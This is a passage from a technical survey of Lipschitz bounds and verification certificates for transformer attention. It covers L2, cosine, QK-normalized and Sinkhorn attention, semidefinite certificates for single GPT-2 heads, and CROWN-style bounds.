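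L2 attention also restricts the values. Each head multiplies the weighted average of the tokens by W_QᵀW_Q/√d_k before it applies W_V, so each value depends on its token only through the query. Without this step, two tokens could have very different values because they differ in a direction that W_Q maps to zero, which does not affect the distances. A small shift in weight between those tokens could then change the output greatly.

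For one head, the resulting Lipschitz bound in Euclidean length is

√(n/d_k)·(4c + 1)·‖W_Q‖²‖W_V‖,

which grows like √n log n and does not depend on the length of the tokens. (The theorem prints ‖W_Q‖ to the first power, which is too small even for a single token if ‖W_Q‖ > 1.) With d_k = 64 and both norms equal to 1, the bound is about 14 for 100 tokens and 1,370 for 100,000. In the sup-norm, the bound grows only like log n.

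Kim and colleagues tested how much the design hurts performance on a character-level language task using the Penn Treebank. With tuned learning rates, L2 attention with separate query and key matrices performed about as well as dot-product attention, and using one matrix for both made it slightly worse. Matching the number of parameters did not close the gap. The table shows the test loss with a fixed learning rate, where lower is better. The "contractive" version divides the attention layer by the upper bound on its sup-norm Lipschitz constant, which makes that constant at most 1.

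| Layers | 2 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product | 1.061 | 1.021 | 1.025 | failed | failed |
| L2, W_Q = W_K | 1.168 | 1.023 | 1.019 | 1.008 | 1.034 |
| Contractive L2 | 1.246 | 1.103 | 1.072 | 1.060 | 1.031 |

The contractive version needs many more layers to reach a similar loss, but it trains stably at depths where dot-product attention fails. The experiment used small models and does not show how much the constraint would hinder a large one.

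### Cosine attention and QK normalization

*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the dot product between queries and keys but limits the length of both vectors. Its scaled cosine attention divides each query q by √(‖q‖² + ε) and normalizes keys and values in the same way. Each score is τ times the dot product of a normalized query and a normalized key, and a factor ν multiplies the output. Since the normalized vectors have length below 1, every score lies in [−τ, τ].

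QK normalization applies RMSNorm to queries and keys but not to values. Each query and key then has length at most √d_k, so the scores lie in [−√d_k, √d_k] after division by √d_k. If the layer has learned gains, τ is √d_k times the largest product of a query gain and the key gain for the same coordinate.

Bounded scores limit how unevenly a row can divide its attention. For two keys j and l,

pᵢⱼ/pᵢₗ = exp(sᵢⱼ − sᵢₗ) ≤ e^(2τ),

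because the two scores are at most 2τ apart. Every other key thus has at least e^(−2τ) times the largest weight, and since the row sums to 1, no weight exceeds

e^(2τ)/(n − 1 + e^(2τ)).

For τ = 1 and 1,000 keys, this limit is 0.7%. Without a mask, the limit stops the growth with √n, as the score limit S did for dot-product attention. With a causal mask, the early rows have few keys, so the column sum can still grow, but only like log n. For τ = 1 and 100,000 tokens, the sum is at most 71, so the factor √c is at most 8.4, compared with √n = 316.

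The product constraint on query-key scores requires bounds on the lengths of q and k. QK normalization bounds both for all inputs, so an LMI can use the constraint globally. The constraint on the product of weights and values still requires a bound on the values. Consider the tokens (1, 0), (0, R) and (0, −R) with all weight matrices equal to the identity. With unnormalized scores, the first output changed at the rate 0.42R² + 0.58. With cosine scores and τ = 1, the rate is 0.42R + 0.58. This rate grows more slowly but is still unbounded, so QK normalization alone does not make attention globally Lipschitz.

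Qi and colleagues avoid this because they also normalize the values. Their Euclidean bound is

(2ν/√ε)·[n(n − 1)τ‖W_K‖ + (n − 1)τ‖W_Q‖ + n‖W_V‖].

The growth with n² comes from the proof. The three-term calculation for dot-product attention, applied to vectors of length at most 1, gives

(ν/√ε)·[√n·τ‖W_K‖ + τ‖W_Q‖ + √n‖W_V‖].

For 100 tokens, τ = 10, ν = 1 and spectral norms of 1, the bracket times its leading factor is 120/√ε, compared with about 200,000/√ε for the published bound.

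On ImageNet classification, a small LipsFormer model reached 81.6% accuracy after 100 epochs with cosine attention and 81.3% with L2 attention, while training with dot-product attention diverged. LipsFormer replaces LayerNorm with a layer that only subtracts the mean and rescales, so nothing else in the network limited the norms of the token vectors entering attention. The result therefore does not show that dot-product attention would diverge after ordinary normalization.

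After 300 epochs the model reached 83.5%, compared with 82.7% for CSwin, the design that Qi and colleagues built on. They also added convolutions, which contributed 0.9 points in the 100-epoch tests, so bounded attention may not explain the gain. The Lipschitz guarantee holds at the start of training, but afterwards it holds only if the learned scales stay within limits. The bound for the whole network also assumes that each residual update has a weight of 1 divided by the number of residual blocks. That weight is at most 0.04 in the small model, but the best test run started at 0.2.

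### The stabilizer

Both designs divide by the length of a vector, so their slope is steep when that vector is near zero. This explains the factor 1/√ε in LipsFormer's bound. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026), a study of attention failures in low-precision training, uses ε = 10⁻⁶ for QK normalization. *DNT* (2025), which presents a heavily normalized transformer, defines QK normalization without a stabilizing ε.

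With ε = 0, the output can jump as a token crosses zero. Let the tokens be (0, t), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with identity weight matrices, unnormalized values and τ = 2. For a tiny positive t, the first query normalizes to (0, 1), and the second coordinate of its output is about 0.49. For a tiny negative t, the query normalizes to (0, −1), and that coordinate is about −0.49. No Lipschitz bound holds across this jump, although every score stays between −2 and 2. A certificate has to use the ε in the code that runs, and if that value is zero, it has to prove that no query or key comes close to zero.

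Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, avoid the division by computing queries and keys from sines and cosines of a learned projection of the token. These features have a fixed length, and their slope is at most the spectral norm of the projection, so they have no steep point at zero.

### Temperature

The score limit τ acts as an inverse temperature. Reducing τ lowers the key and query terms in the Lipschitz bound proportionally and e^(2τ) exponentially. It also narrows the range of possible scores, which affects the accuracy of semidefinite certificates for a single head.

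*Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) gives an exact formula for the sensitivity of softmax, measuring the score change by its largest absolute entry and the weight change by the sum of its absolute entries. For cosine scores, the sensitivity to a change in the cosines is τ·θ(p), where θ(p) depends only on the weights p. The value of θ(p) is 4a(1 − a), where a and 1 − a are the total weights of two groups of keys, split as evenly as possible by weight. It is 0 when one key has all the weight, and 1 for the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) or for equal weights on any even number of keys. By this measure, reducing τ makes softmax less sensitive, but spreading attention over more keys does not.

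A small τ spreads attention more evenly across the keys. To give one key 90% of a row's weight, e^(2τ) must be at least 9(n − 1), so τ must be at least 4.6 for 1,000 keys and 6.9 for 100,000. A head with a fixed τ therefore loses the ability to single out one token as the context grows. *SharpDraft* (2026), a method for speeding up long text generation, counters this by scaling up the queries as the number of keys increases.

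How fast τ has to grow depends on the scores. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, count how many other scores in a row lie within each distance of the highest one, and derive a critical inverse temperature from this count. Softmax cannot separate the leading keys well below this value, and attention collapses onto very few of them well above it. The critical value grows at a rate between √(log n) and (log n)², depending on the score distribution.

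If any row can attend to any key, sharp attention cannot have a Euclidean bound independent of n. Once τ is large enough for one row to put 90% of its weight on a key, all n rows can put that much weight on the same key, and the bound must again grow like √n.

*Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports that measured softmax Jacobians follow 1/(4T), where T is the temperature, and level off at low T. The 1/(4T) trend is half the Euclidean worst case of 1/(2T), so it should not replace the worst case in a certificate.

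### QK normalization in released models

The open-weight language models Qwen 3 and OLMo 3 use QK normalization, according to Tao and colleagues, and *ViT-5* (2026) lists Gemma 3 as well. Developers usually adopt it to stabilize training, because queries and keys can otherwise grow longer and produce large scores that saturate softmax. ViT-5, a vision transformer, uses it because it made sudden spikes in the training loss rarer.

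*MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports attention scores of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lacks QK normalization. The largest scores come from heads that send most of their attention to a sink token. With QK normalization, gains of 1 and d_k = 128, no score can exceed 11.3 in absolute value. This limit still allows one attention weight to be about 7 billion times another, so at practical context lengths it does little to reduce the √n in a certificate.

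The limit of 11.3 depends on normalizing each head separately. OLMo 3 instead normalizes the queries of all heads together as one long vector, so a single head can take up the whole length. With 32 heads, its scores can then reach 32 times the per-head limit, or 362. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) reports that with this layer-wise normalization, a few heads came to dominate and their scores kept growing. Normalizing each head separately stopped the growth.

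Learned gains can also raise the limit. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026), a study of small language models, starts the query and key gains at 2, which multiplies the limit by four. In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a model for predictions from tables, the gains kept growing during a development run while the training loss stayed almost constant. The released version drops the query and key gains. Instead, it has one learned coefficient per head that scales the scores with context length, and weight decay discourages that coefficient from growing. A certificate for fixed weights can include the gains because they are known, but a bound computed before training ends may not hold afterwards.

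QK-Clip, an alternative to normalization, shrinks the query and key weights when the largest observed score passes a threshold. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) compared the two in models with 400 million parameters and found a lower training loss with normalization throughout. Unlike normalization, QK-Clip does not guarantee a bound on the scores for every input, because it uses only the largest score observed so far.

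QK normalization discards the lengths of queries and keys, which a model can otherwise use. Without it, a long query sharpens its whole row of attention, and a long key changes one token's score in every row. Tao and colleagues tested whether models use key lengths by exchanging them between tokens in different texts. The exchange raised the loss by 0.188 in a 190-million-parameter model with standard attention, but by 0.00012 with QK normalization. Models trained with normalization can compensate, however, and at 7 billion parameters the validation loss was 2.90 with it and 2.89 without. Normalization did make attention distinguish relevant sentences from distracting text less clearly. When the prompt contained one relevant passage, the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.238 with normalization and 0.272 without.

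### Sinkhorn attention

Sinkhorn attention exponentiates the scores, as softmax does, but then alternately rescales the rows and columns until all of them sum to 1. The resulting matrix is doubly stochastic, so each token receives a total attention of 1. Such a matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices and therefore has spectral norm 1, whereas a softmax matrix for n tokens can have spectral norm √n.

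Pethick proves that with normalized inputs and scores in [−τ, τ], the head has Lipschitz bound

(1 + 2τe^(4τ))·‖W_V‖‖W_O‖

at every context length. The 1 comes from the changed values. For the changed weights, Pethick shows that two weights in one row differ by at most a factor e^(4τ). The scores contribute e^(2τ), as in softmax, and the rescaling of the columns contributes another e^(2τ). No weight is then larger than about e^(4τ)/n, which cancels the growth with n elsewhere in the proof. The bound is 1.3 for τ = 0.1, 110 for τ = 1 and 4.9 billion for τ = 5.

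The exponential is not necessary. A small score change dC changes the weights by dPᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼrᵢⱼ, where r is dC plus a correction for each row and each column that keeps all the sums at 1. These corrections make r the remainder of a weighted least-squares fit, so

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼrᵢⱼ² ≤ Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ(dCᵢⱼ)².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the changed queries then contribute at most τ, because the rows sum to 1. The changed keys also contribute at most τ, because the columns sum to 1. The Lipschitz bound becomes

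(1 + 2τ)·‖W_V‖‖W_O‖,

which is 3 for τ = 1 and 11 for τ = 5. This is the three-term bound for dot-product attention with the largest column sum c equal to 1.

Both bounds require the exact doubly stochastic matrix, but a program stops rescaling after finitely many steps. More seriously, Sinkhorn attention does not work with a causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1. Each column must also sum to 1, so no later token can attend to the first. The second token must then attend only to itself, and so on down the sequence. The identity is therefore the only doubly stochastic matrix that respects a causal mask, so a language model that generates text from left to right cannot use this design to combine tokens.

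### When bounded scores are necessary

Attention can have a finite Lipschitz constant even if its scores are unbounded. In L2 attention, for example, scores can be arbitrarily negative, but the constant is finite for every context length.

Bounded scores are not sufficient for bounded sensitivity either. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) lists soft-capping as one method, which passes each score through a bounded function such as τ·tanh(s/τ). This function has slope 1 at zero. With the scalar tokens 0, 10 and −10, the first token's scores are all zero, so the cap leaves the derivative of its output at 67, and this derivative still grows without limit as the tokens get larger. A bound requires limits on how large the scores can be, how fast they can change, and how large the values can be. Normalizing queries, keys and values with a positive ε is enough.

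If a normalization layer with positive ε comes before attention, proving a finite bound doesn't require normalizing the queries and keys again. Pethick makes this point for Sinkhorn attention, where the input normalization and the limits on the weight matrices already keep the scores in [−τ, τ]. He notes that the argument extends to softmax attention through Castin and colleagues' bound for bounded inputs.

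QK normalization can increase the worst-case sensitivity. In the earlier example of a normalized token with a zero query, adding QK normalization with ε = 10⁻⁶ raises the derivative from about 342 to about 42,700, because the slope of the second normalization at a zero query is 1,000. The same layer reduces the sensitivity when the query's root-mean-square size is well above 1. Its effect on a global bound therefore depends on the shortest query the model can produce.

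## Semidefinite certificates for one attention head

The Lipschitz bounds for attention multiply separate worst cases, such as the longest token and the steepest point of softmax. A certificate for one text can instead use the scores and values the head computes on that text. Ataei constructs such certificates for a single head with semidefinite programming and proves how far they can be from the true worst case. He also proves that some versions of the problem have no efficient solution.

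### The certification problem

Take one head with fixed weights and one query position i. Each token xⱼ may vary in a known set around its value x̄ⱼ on the given text. The set is either a ball, ‖xⱼ − x̄ⱼ‖ ≤ ρ, or a box, which limits each coordinate separately. With the vector c as the direction in which we read the output, the quantity to bound is

φ = Σⱼ pⱼhⱼ, where hⱼ = cᵀW_O W_V xⱼ, p = softmax(s) and sⱼ = xⱼᵀAxᵢ.

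If c is the difference between the output vectors of two words, φ measures how much this head directly favours one word over the other. Let φ* be the largest value of φ over all allowed tokens. The gap of a certificate r ≥ φ* is r − φ*. Running the same procedure with −c gives a lower limit on φ.

When ρ is small, φ changes in proportion to ρ. If the gap is also proportional to ρ, the certificate overestimates the change by about the same percentage at every small radius. Ataei calls such a certificate first-order. The gap of a second-order certificate is proportional to ρ², so the percentage overestimate goes to zero as the radius does.

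Bounding scores and values separately can produce a first-order error even with two keys. Suppose one key has score 0 and value 0, and the other has score t/2 and value 1 − 2t, with t between −0.1 and 0.1. Increasing t raises the second key's score and lowers its value. The output is 0.5 at t = 0 and reaches its maximum, 0.585, at t = −0.1. Bounding scores and values separately pairs the largest value, 1.2, with the largest weight, 0.5125, although they occur at opposite ends of the range. This gives 0.615, which overestimates the upward movement by 35%. If t is between −0.01 and 0.01, the overestimate is still 29%.

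### A fixed query makes the problem easy

If the query token does not move, each score depends on only one moving token, and we can compute φ* to any accuracy. The output is at least λ exactly when

Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) ≥ 0.

The tokens vary independently, so the largest value of this sum is the sum of the largest values of its terms. That total falls as λ rises and equals zero at λ = φ*. In the example with two keys, solving −λ + e^(−0.05)(1.2 − λ) = 0 gives λ = 0.585.

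Each term is a small problem because it depends on each token only through the pair (sⱼ, hⱼ). When the token ranges over a ball, this pair ranges over a filled ellipse, and when the token ranges over a box, the pair ranges over a polygon. The whole computation also finds tokens that attain the worst case. On GPT-2 small it takes a median of 0.13 seconds per head and text.

The method also covers explicit lists of replacement tokens, such as synonyms, even if the query has alternatives too. We solve one fixed-query problem per candidate query and take the largest result. The number of problems is therefore the number of candidate queries, even though the number of possible texts grows exponentially with the number of tokens.

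### A varying query over boxes is NP-hard

Ataei proves that the problem is NP-hard for two tokens in boxes if one of them is the query. In his construction, the values are fixed at 1 for the first token and 0 for the second. The second token has score 0, and the first has score uᵀQu′/T, where u and u′ are the varying parts of the two tokens, Q is a matrix of integers and T is a scaling constant. The output is the logistic sigmoid of the first token's score, so maximizing the output means maximizing uᵀQu′ over vectors with entries between −1 and 1.

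This maximum encodes the maximum cut problem, a famous hard problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. For every graph, it is easy to construct a matrix Q for which the largest value of uᵀQu′ is four times the number of edges in the maximum cut. An efficient exact certificate for two-token heads would therefore solve the maximum cut problem efficiently.

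Even approximate answers are hard to compute. Ataei considers heads whose one varying score ranges over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. At length 2, the weight of the first token varies between 0.27 and 0.73. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always return a certificate within 0.5% of the output's range. Such a certificate would determine the maximum cut to within a factor of 1.038, and Johan Håstad proved that achieving any factor below 17/16 (about 1.063) is NP-hard.

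This hardness comes from the query-key product, which limits which scores can occur together, and not from softmax. In the construction, softmax is an increasing function of one score, so knowing its exact worst case for every score interval would not help. If the scores vary freely in intervals and the values are fixed, the problem is easy. The derivative of φ with respect to sⱼ is pⱼ(hⱼ − φ), so at the maximum, keys with values above φ have their highest possible scores and keys with values below φ have their lowest. After sorting the n keys by value, only n + 1 combinations need to be checked.

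Both theorems concern boxes, whose corners encode the cuts. For two tokens in balls centred at zero, with fixed values, the largest score is a spectral norm times the two radii, which is easy to compute. Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is for balls with more keys or varying values. The theorems also concern worst-case heads, and the problem may be easier for a trained head.

### The moment matrix

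The relaxation replaces the hard problem with a larger convex one whose optimum is never lower. Let uⱼ = xⱼ − x̄ⱼ be the change in token j, and stack all the changes and all the attention weights in one vector ξ. The moment matrix is

X = [1, ξᵀ; ξ, ξξᵀ].

Every product of two unknowns is now an entry of X. The scores contain products of uᵢ and uⱼ, and the output contains products of pⱼ and uⱼ, so both are linear in X. As in the lifted product equation, the constant 1 is treated as a variable. A true moment matrix has no negative eigenvalue and has rank one. The relaxation keeps the eigenvalue condition and drops the rank condition, which is not convex. Its dual problem is to find constraint weights, as in the S-procedure.

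One can read the entries of X as averages over random tokens and weights, with the means in the first row and the mean products elsewhere. Without the rank condition, the unknowns may vary around their means, and correlations that no single input has can improve the relaxation's optimal value.

### Softmax between a cone and a secant

Let tⱼ = sⱼ − lse(s), with β = 1, so that pⱼ = exp(tⱼ). This equation is not a convex constraint, but one of the two inequalities that make it up, pⱼ ≥ exp(tⱼ), is. It describes the region on or above the exponential curve, which is a slice of the exponential cone, so solvers can handle it exactly.

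For the other half, Ataei first computes an interval that must contain tⱼ, then requires pⱼ to lie below the secant, the straight line that joins the ends of the curve over this interval. For a weight of about 0.5, the secant is at most about 0.0006 above the curve if the interval has width 0.1, and at most about 0.0025 above it if the width is 0.2. The weights must also sum to 1.

The intervals for tⱼ come from intervals for the scores, which Ataei computes with a small semidefinite program for each key. On GPT-2 small, these score intervals were a median of 3.3 times narrower than those from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

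### Coupling weights and values

So far, the entries of X that stand for the product pⱼuⱼ have only a loose connection to pⱼ and uⱼ. Call this block of entries yⱼ. Since the weight lies between 0 and 1 and uⱼ has length at most ρ, the true product satisfies

‖yⱼ‖ ≤ ρpⱼ and ‖uⱼ − yⱼ‖ ≤ ρ(1 − pⱼ).

The relaxation includes both inequalities. It also uses the fact that the products of one token change with all n weights add up to that token change, because the weights sum to 1.

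A further constraint limits how much a weight can vary around its mean. If pⱼ lies between ℓ and m, then (pⱼ − ℓ)(m − pⱼ) ≥ 0, which is linear in pⱼ and pⱼ², both entries of X. On small synthetic heads, the gap shrank as a power of ρ, with an exponent between 2.00 and 2.02 under this constraint and between 1.10 and 1.35 under the weaker condition pⱼ² ≤ pⱼ.

On an example equivalent to the two-key head above, the full relaxation returned the true worst case to solver precision.

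### Why the gap shrinks with the square of the radius

The means of the token changes in X always lie in the allowed balls, so they form an allowed input, and the output at this input is at most φ*. Ataei bounds the gap by comparing the relaxation's output with the output at this input. The two outputs can differ for three reasons.

The secant allows a weight to exceed exp(tⱼ) by up to about w²/8 times the weight, where w is the width of the interval for tⱼ. Since w is proportional to ρ, the maximum excess is proportional to ρ². Excess weight dⱼ on a key raises the output by dⱼ times the difference between the key's value and the average value, so excess weight on a key with a below-average value doesn't loosen the certificate.

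When the changes in the query and a key lie in balls of radius ρ, correlation between them can shift a score by at most ‖A‖ρ². When they lie in boxes, the moment relaxation can be loose even on small examples. With Q = [1, 1; 1, −1] and entries of u and u′ between −ρ and ρ, the largest value of uᵀQu′ is 2ρ², but the relaxation gives a bound of 2.83ρ².

Finally, a weight can be correlated with the change in its own token. This adds at most half the width of the weight's interval times the largest possible change in that key's value. Both factors are proportional to ρ.

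The total gap is thus at most Kρ² for small ρ. The constant K depends on ‖A‖, the token norms and the spread of the values, but not directly on the number of tokens or their dimension. Reducing the radius tenfold is enough to make the gap 100 times smaller, whereas a first-order certificate needs a hundredfold reduction.

Ataei also proves that the exponent 2 cannot be improved for this relaxation. In his example, one key moves in a disc, with its score changing along one axis and its value along the other. When he solved the relaxation for radii ρ from 0.0125 to 0.2, the gap divided by ρ² stayed between 0.0080 and 0.0122. The secant causes this gap, so a tighter treatment of the product would not remove it.

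### Results on GPT-2 small

Ataei tested the certificate on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with five short texts. Each token vector that the head reads could move within a ball whose radius was a fixed percentage of the vector's norm, and c pointed along the head's unperturbed output. The balls surround the vectors after LayerNorm, so the results do not account for the steepness of normalization near zero.

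He compared the certificate with CROWN, which bounds a network by linear functions, and with α-CROWN, which also optimizes their slopes. The first-order certificate in the table bounds the weights and values separately. Each entry is the median gap as a percentage of the distance between the smallest and largest outputs. The gap is measured from the exact worst case when the query is fixed, and from the worst case that a search found when the query moves.

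| Query token | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | First-order | Semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 17.2 | 0.39 |
| Fixed | 1% | 11.3 | 9.0 | 19.3 | 2.2 |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5 | 19.9 | 21.5 | 4.8 |
| Moving | 0.1% | 8.3 | 7.2 | 20.5 | 0.93 |
| Moving | 0.5% | 63.6 | 52.7 | 23.3 | 4.8 |
| Moving | 1% | 217 | 172 | 26.9 | 9.8 |

The semidefinite certificate was tighter than both CROWN methods in all 5,760 cases, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The advantage was about fourfold with a fixed query and grew with the radius ρ when the query moved. Giving α-CROWN more optimization steps changed the ratio by less than 0.1%. Over the smallest radii, the semidefinite gap grew like ρ^2.04, close to the predicted ρ^2. CROWN's gap also grew roughly like ρ^2, but with a larger constant and no theorem guaranteeing that rate.

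The semidefinite certificate is accurate only for small perturbations because GPT-2's attention weights are very sensitive to them. At a radius of 1%, the widest interval for the logarithm of a weight had a median width of 2.65, so the weight could change 14-fold. Over three query positions at this radius, the certificate's median gap was 13.5%, and the gap was at most 10% in only 37% of cases.

Splitting the score intervals reduces the gap further. Each split divides one key's score interval in half and computes a bound for each half. The larger of the two bounds is a certificate for the whole interval. On one text, using up to 24 solves per head reduced the median gap at a radius of 1% from 8.7% to 2.0%.

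### Cost as tokens are added

A head of GPT-2 small depends on each 768-dimensional token only through its query, key and value, which have 64 coordinates each. Representing each token by these 192 numbers therefore doesn't weaken the certificate, and it reduces the moment matrix to about a sixteenth as many entries. The matrix still grows by 193 rows and columns with every token. GPT-2 is causal, so the query at position 4, counting from zero, attends to five tokens.

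| Query position | Tokens read | Rows of the moment matrix | Median solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 966 | 22 seconds |
| 8 | 9 | 1,738 | 115 seconds |
| 12 | 13 | 2,510 | 382 seconds |

The time grows roughly with the cube of the number of tokens. At that rate, a query that attends to 100 tokens would take about two days for one head and one direction c. In the comparison at position 4, CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case and α-CROWN took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds.

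Ataei proposes a relaxation that takes less computation. His proof uses only the parts of X that involve the constant, the query, one key and that key's weight. The relaxation requires the eigenvalue condition only for these n smaller matrices, which have at most 386 rows each. It keeps the second-order guarantee, and the size of the program grows only linearly with n. He has not measured how much accuracy the relaxation loses. The first-order certificate is much faster to compute. Once the score and value bounds are known, a sorting procedure solves it for a million keys in 1.4 seconds.

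Numerical error can also put a solver's answer slightly below the true optimum. In a preliminary run on synthetic heads, 230 of 60,154 solver results were lower than an output that some allowed input produced. Ataei corrects for this by turning the solver's approximate dual solution into a valid upper bound, which raised the result on GPT-2 by a median of only 2 × 10⁻⁷. The correction includes a generous allowance for rounding errors, but Ataei notes that the allowance is not a full proof in interval arithmetic.

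### Bounding one operation at a time

CROWN replaces each nonlinear operation with one linear function above it and one below it, both valid on the interval that contains the operation's inputs. It then substitutes these functions backward through the network until it has a bound that is linear in the original input. CROWN is fast because the maximum of a linear function over a ball has a simple formula.

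For a product xy with x ≥ ℓₓ and y ≥ ℓ_y, a linear lower bound comes from (x − ℓₓ)(y − ℓ_y) ≥ 0, or

xy ≥ ℓ_y x + ℓₓ y − ℓₓℓ_y.

The upper ends of the intervals give a second lower bound in the same way. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) mixes the two bounds and lets an optimizer choose the proportions separately for each product. On a three-layer sentiment classifier for Yelp reviews, the average certified Euclidean radius for a change to one word's vector rose from 0.130 to 0.142. Verifier queries took up to 100 seconds, compared with up to 21 seconds with the fixed bounds.

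At the midpoint of the two intervals, every such mixture is too low by the product of the intervals' half-widths. Ataei proves that no choice of slopes avoids this kind of error. Suppose x ranges over [−a, a] and y over [−b, b]. The product xy equals ab at the opposite corners (a, b) and (−a, −b), so a linear upper bound must be at least ab at both. Its value at the centre is the average of its values at these corners, so it is at least ab there too, although xy is zero.

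These errors add up because all the intervals are centred on the same input. Suppose the query and the key each have 64 coordinates and each change by a vector of length at most ρ. The inner product of the two changes is at most ρ², and the moment matrix gives exactly this bound. Bounding the 64 coordinate products separately gives at least 64ρ², because any single coordinate can change by ρ.

Ataei measured the same effect on whole GPT-2 blocks, after subtracting the linear part of each block's response. His formula predicted that separate bounds on the operations would exceed the true maximum by a median factor of 140, and CROWN's actual excess had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the prediction at the smaller radii. The factor is much smaller for the output of a single head, where a large part of the response is linear and CROWN captures that part well.

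### Better bounds for softmax

CROWN-BaF, a 2020 method for transformers, splits softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and products, and bounds each of them. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) bounds softmax in one step. A softmax weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so over a box of scores it is smallest at the corner where its own score is lowest and the others are highest. GaLileo starts a linear lower bound at this corner and chooses each slope by checking a single edge of the box. The upper bound starts at the opposite corner. This takes at most 2n cases, whereas the usual way of treating all the scores jointly would take up to 3ⁿ.

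The paper's text reports certified radii up to 3.24 times those of CROWN-BaF, although the largest ratio in its main table is 2.91. The tests used sentiment classifiers with 3 to 12 layers, trained on SST movie reviews and on Yelp, and the two methods took about the same time. On SST, the gain over CROWN-BaF was at most 9% with three layers and between 16% and 31% with twelve. Depth had a much larger effect than the choice of method, since the certified Euclidean radius for the narrowest SST model fell from 0.337 at three layers to 0.0047 at twelve. The tested models omit the division in LayerNorm.

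Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (*Vertex-Softmax*, 2026) solve the softmax step exactly. Their verifier, Vertex-CROWN, takes score intervals and value bounds from CROWN and checks the n + 1 combinations described above, which requires little more computation than one sort. They prove that no valid bound using only the score intervals and fixed values can be tighter. For models with one attention layer, the table gives the percentage of correctly classified handwritten-digit images whose class each method could certify when every pixel may change by up to the given amount.

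| Task | Pixel change | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8 | 91.6 |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

On a complete block with a residual connection and a second network half, taking the better of the two bounds raised the share of Fashion-MNIST clothing images certified at a pixel change of 0.02 from 5.6% to 14.0%. On a small attention block, Vertex-CROWN certified 62.5% of the cases and a branch-and-bound verifier certified 50.0%, with a limit of 600 seconds per case. Vertex-CROWN took less than 0.1 seconds per trial on these small blocks.

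An exact softmax step still ignores the link between scores and values, so on the two-key example it gives 0.615 instead of 0.585. If the key could change its score and its value independently, the score interval and the value range would be the same, and 0.615 would be the true worst case. A bound that uses only these ranges has to cover that case too. This explains why Ataei's first-order certificate is looser than CROWN at small radii in the GPT-2 table. CROWN's linear functions retain the fact that one change in a token affects both its score and its value. When the query moves, CROWN loses more tightness when bounding products as the radius grows, and the first-order certificate is already tighter at 0.5%.

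Another way to keep the link is to carry polynomials through the head. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, represent the possible inputs by variables between −1 and 1. The query-key product is then an exact quadratic polynomial in these variables, and the condition that the weights sum to 1 remains a constraint. They use this to certify which token a head attends to most. Earlier work had assigned the same role to two first-layer heads of GPT-2 small, but when each coordinate of every token could change by 0.0005, one head kept its main target in all 60 test sentences and the other in only 1.7% of them. In deeper layers, the main results rely on a sampled estimate of the remaining error, multiplied by a safety factor, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

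### One text or all inputs

The moment matrix, unlike an integral quadratic constraint, includes the constant 1, so the solver can use the actual scores and values and the size of each ball. This lets it bound attention tightly even though attention satisfies no useful global incremental constraint. A user can estimate how loose the bound is by comparing the certificate with the worst input that a search finds.

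An IQC covers every input signal of finite energy. Ataei's certificate applies to one head, one query position, one direction c and one text, and a new text requires a new solve. It also applies only while the tokens stay in their balls. In a feedback loop, this would need a separate proof, which an IQC that holds globally does not require. The moment matrix grows with every token that the head reads, while the size of the LMI for a loop depends on the state and the filter, not on the number of time steps.

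With a Lipschitz bound or an incremental constraint, the bound on the output change shrinks tenfold when the input change does. A semidefinite certificate is computed for a single radius. It remains valid at smaller radii but becomes loose, so the solver has to run again to get a tighter bound. The certificate also cannot show that two nearby runs converge, because that claim concerns all small distances at once.

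## Bounds for a whole transformer

If two maps with Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂ run one after the other, the combined constant is at most L₁L₂. If a layer adds their outputs, the constant is at most L₁ + L₂. These two rules turn bounds for single layers into a bound for a whole network.

A residual connection computes x + f(x), where the branch f is one half of a block together with the normalization in front of it. The identity has constant 1, so if the branch has constant L, the sum has constant at most 1 + L. A block with an attention branch and a gated-unit branch therefore has constant at most (1 + L_A)(1 + L_M), and the bounds of successive blocks multiply.

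GPT-2 small has 12 blocks and 24 branches. If every branch had constant 1, the bound would be 2²⁴, or about 17 million. The actual bound is far larger because normalization is steep near zero. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a constant of 1 for the rest of each branch, each branch has constant 1,000 and the bound is about 10⁷².

The bound also depends on the choice of norm. With the Euclidean norm over all n tokens, each attention layer can contribute a factor of √n. For 1,024 tokens, that is 32 per layer and about 10¹⁸ over 12 layers. Measuring the largest change to any one token avoids this factor. It doesn't worsen the bounds for normalization and gated units, because they process each token separately.

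### Scaling the branches

Qi and colleagues multiply each branch by a small weight α, so that x + αf(x) has constant at most 1 + αL. Let S be the number of branches and κ the largest branch constant, and set α = 1/S. Since 1 + t ≤ eᵗ for every t,

(1 + κ/S)^S ≤ e^κ,

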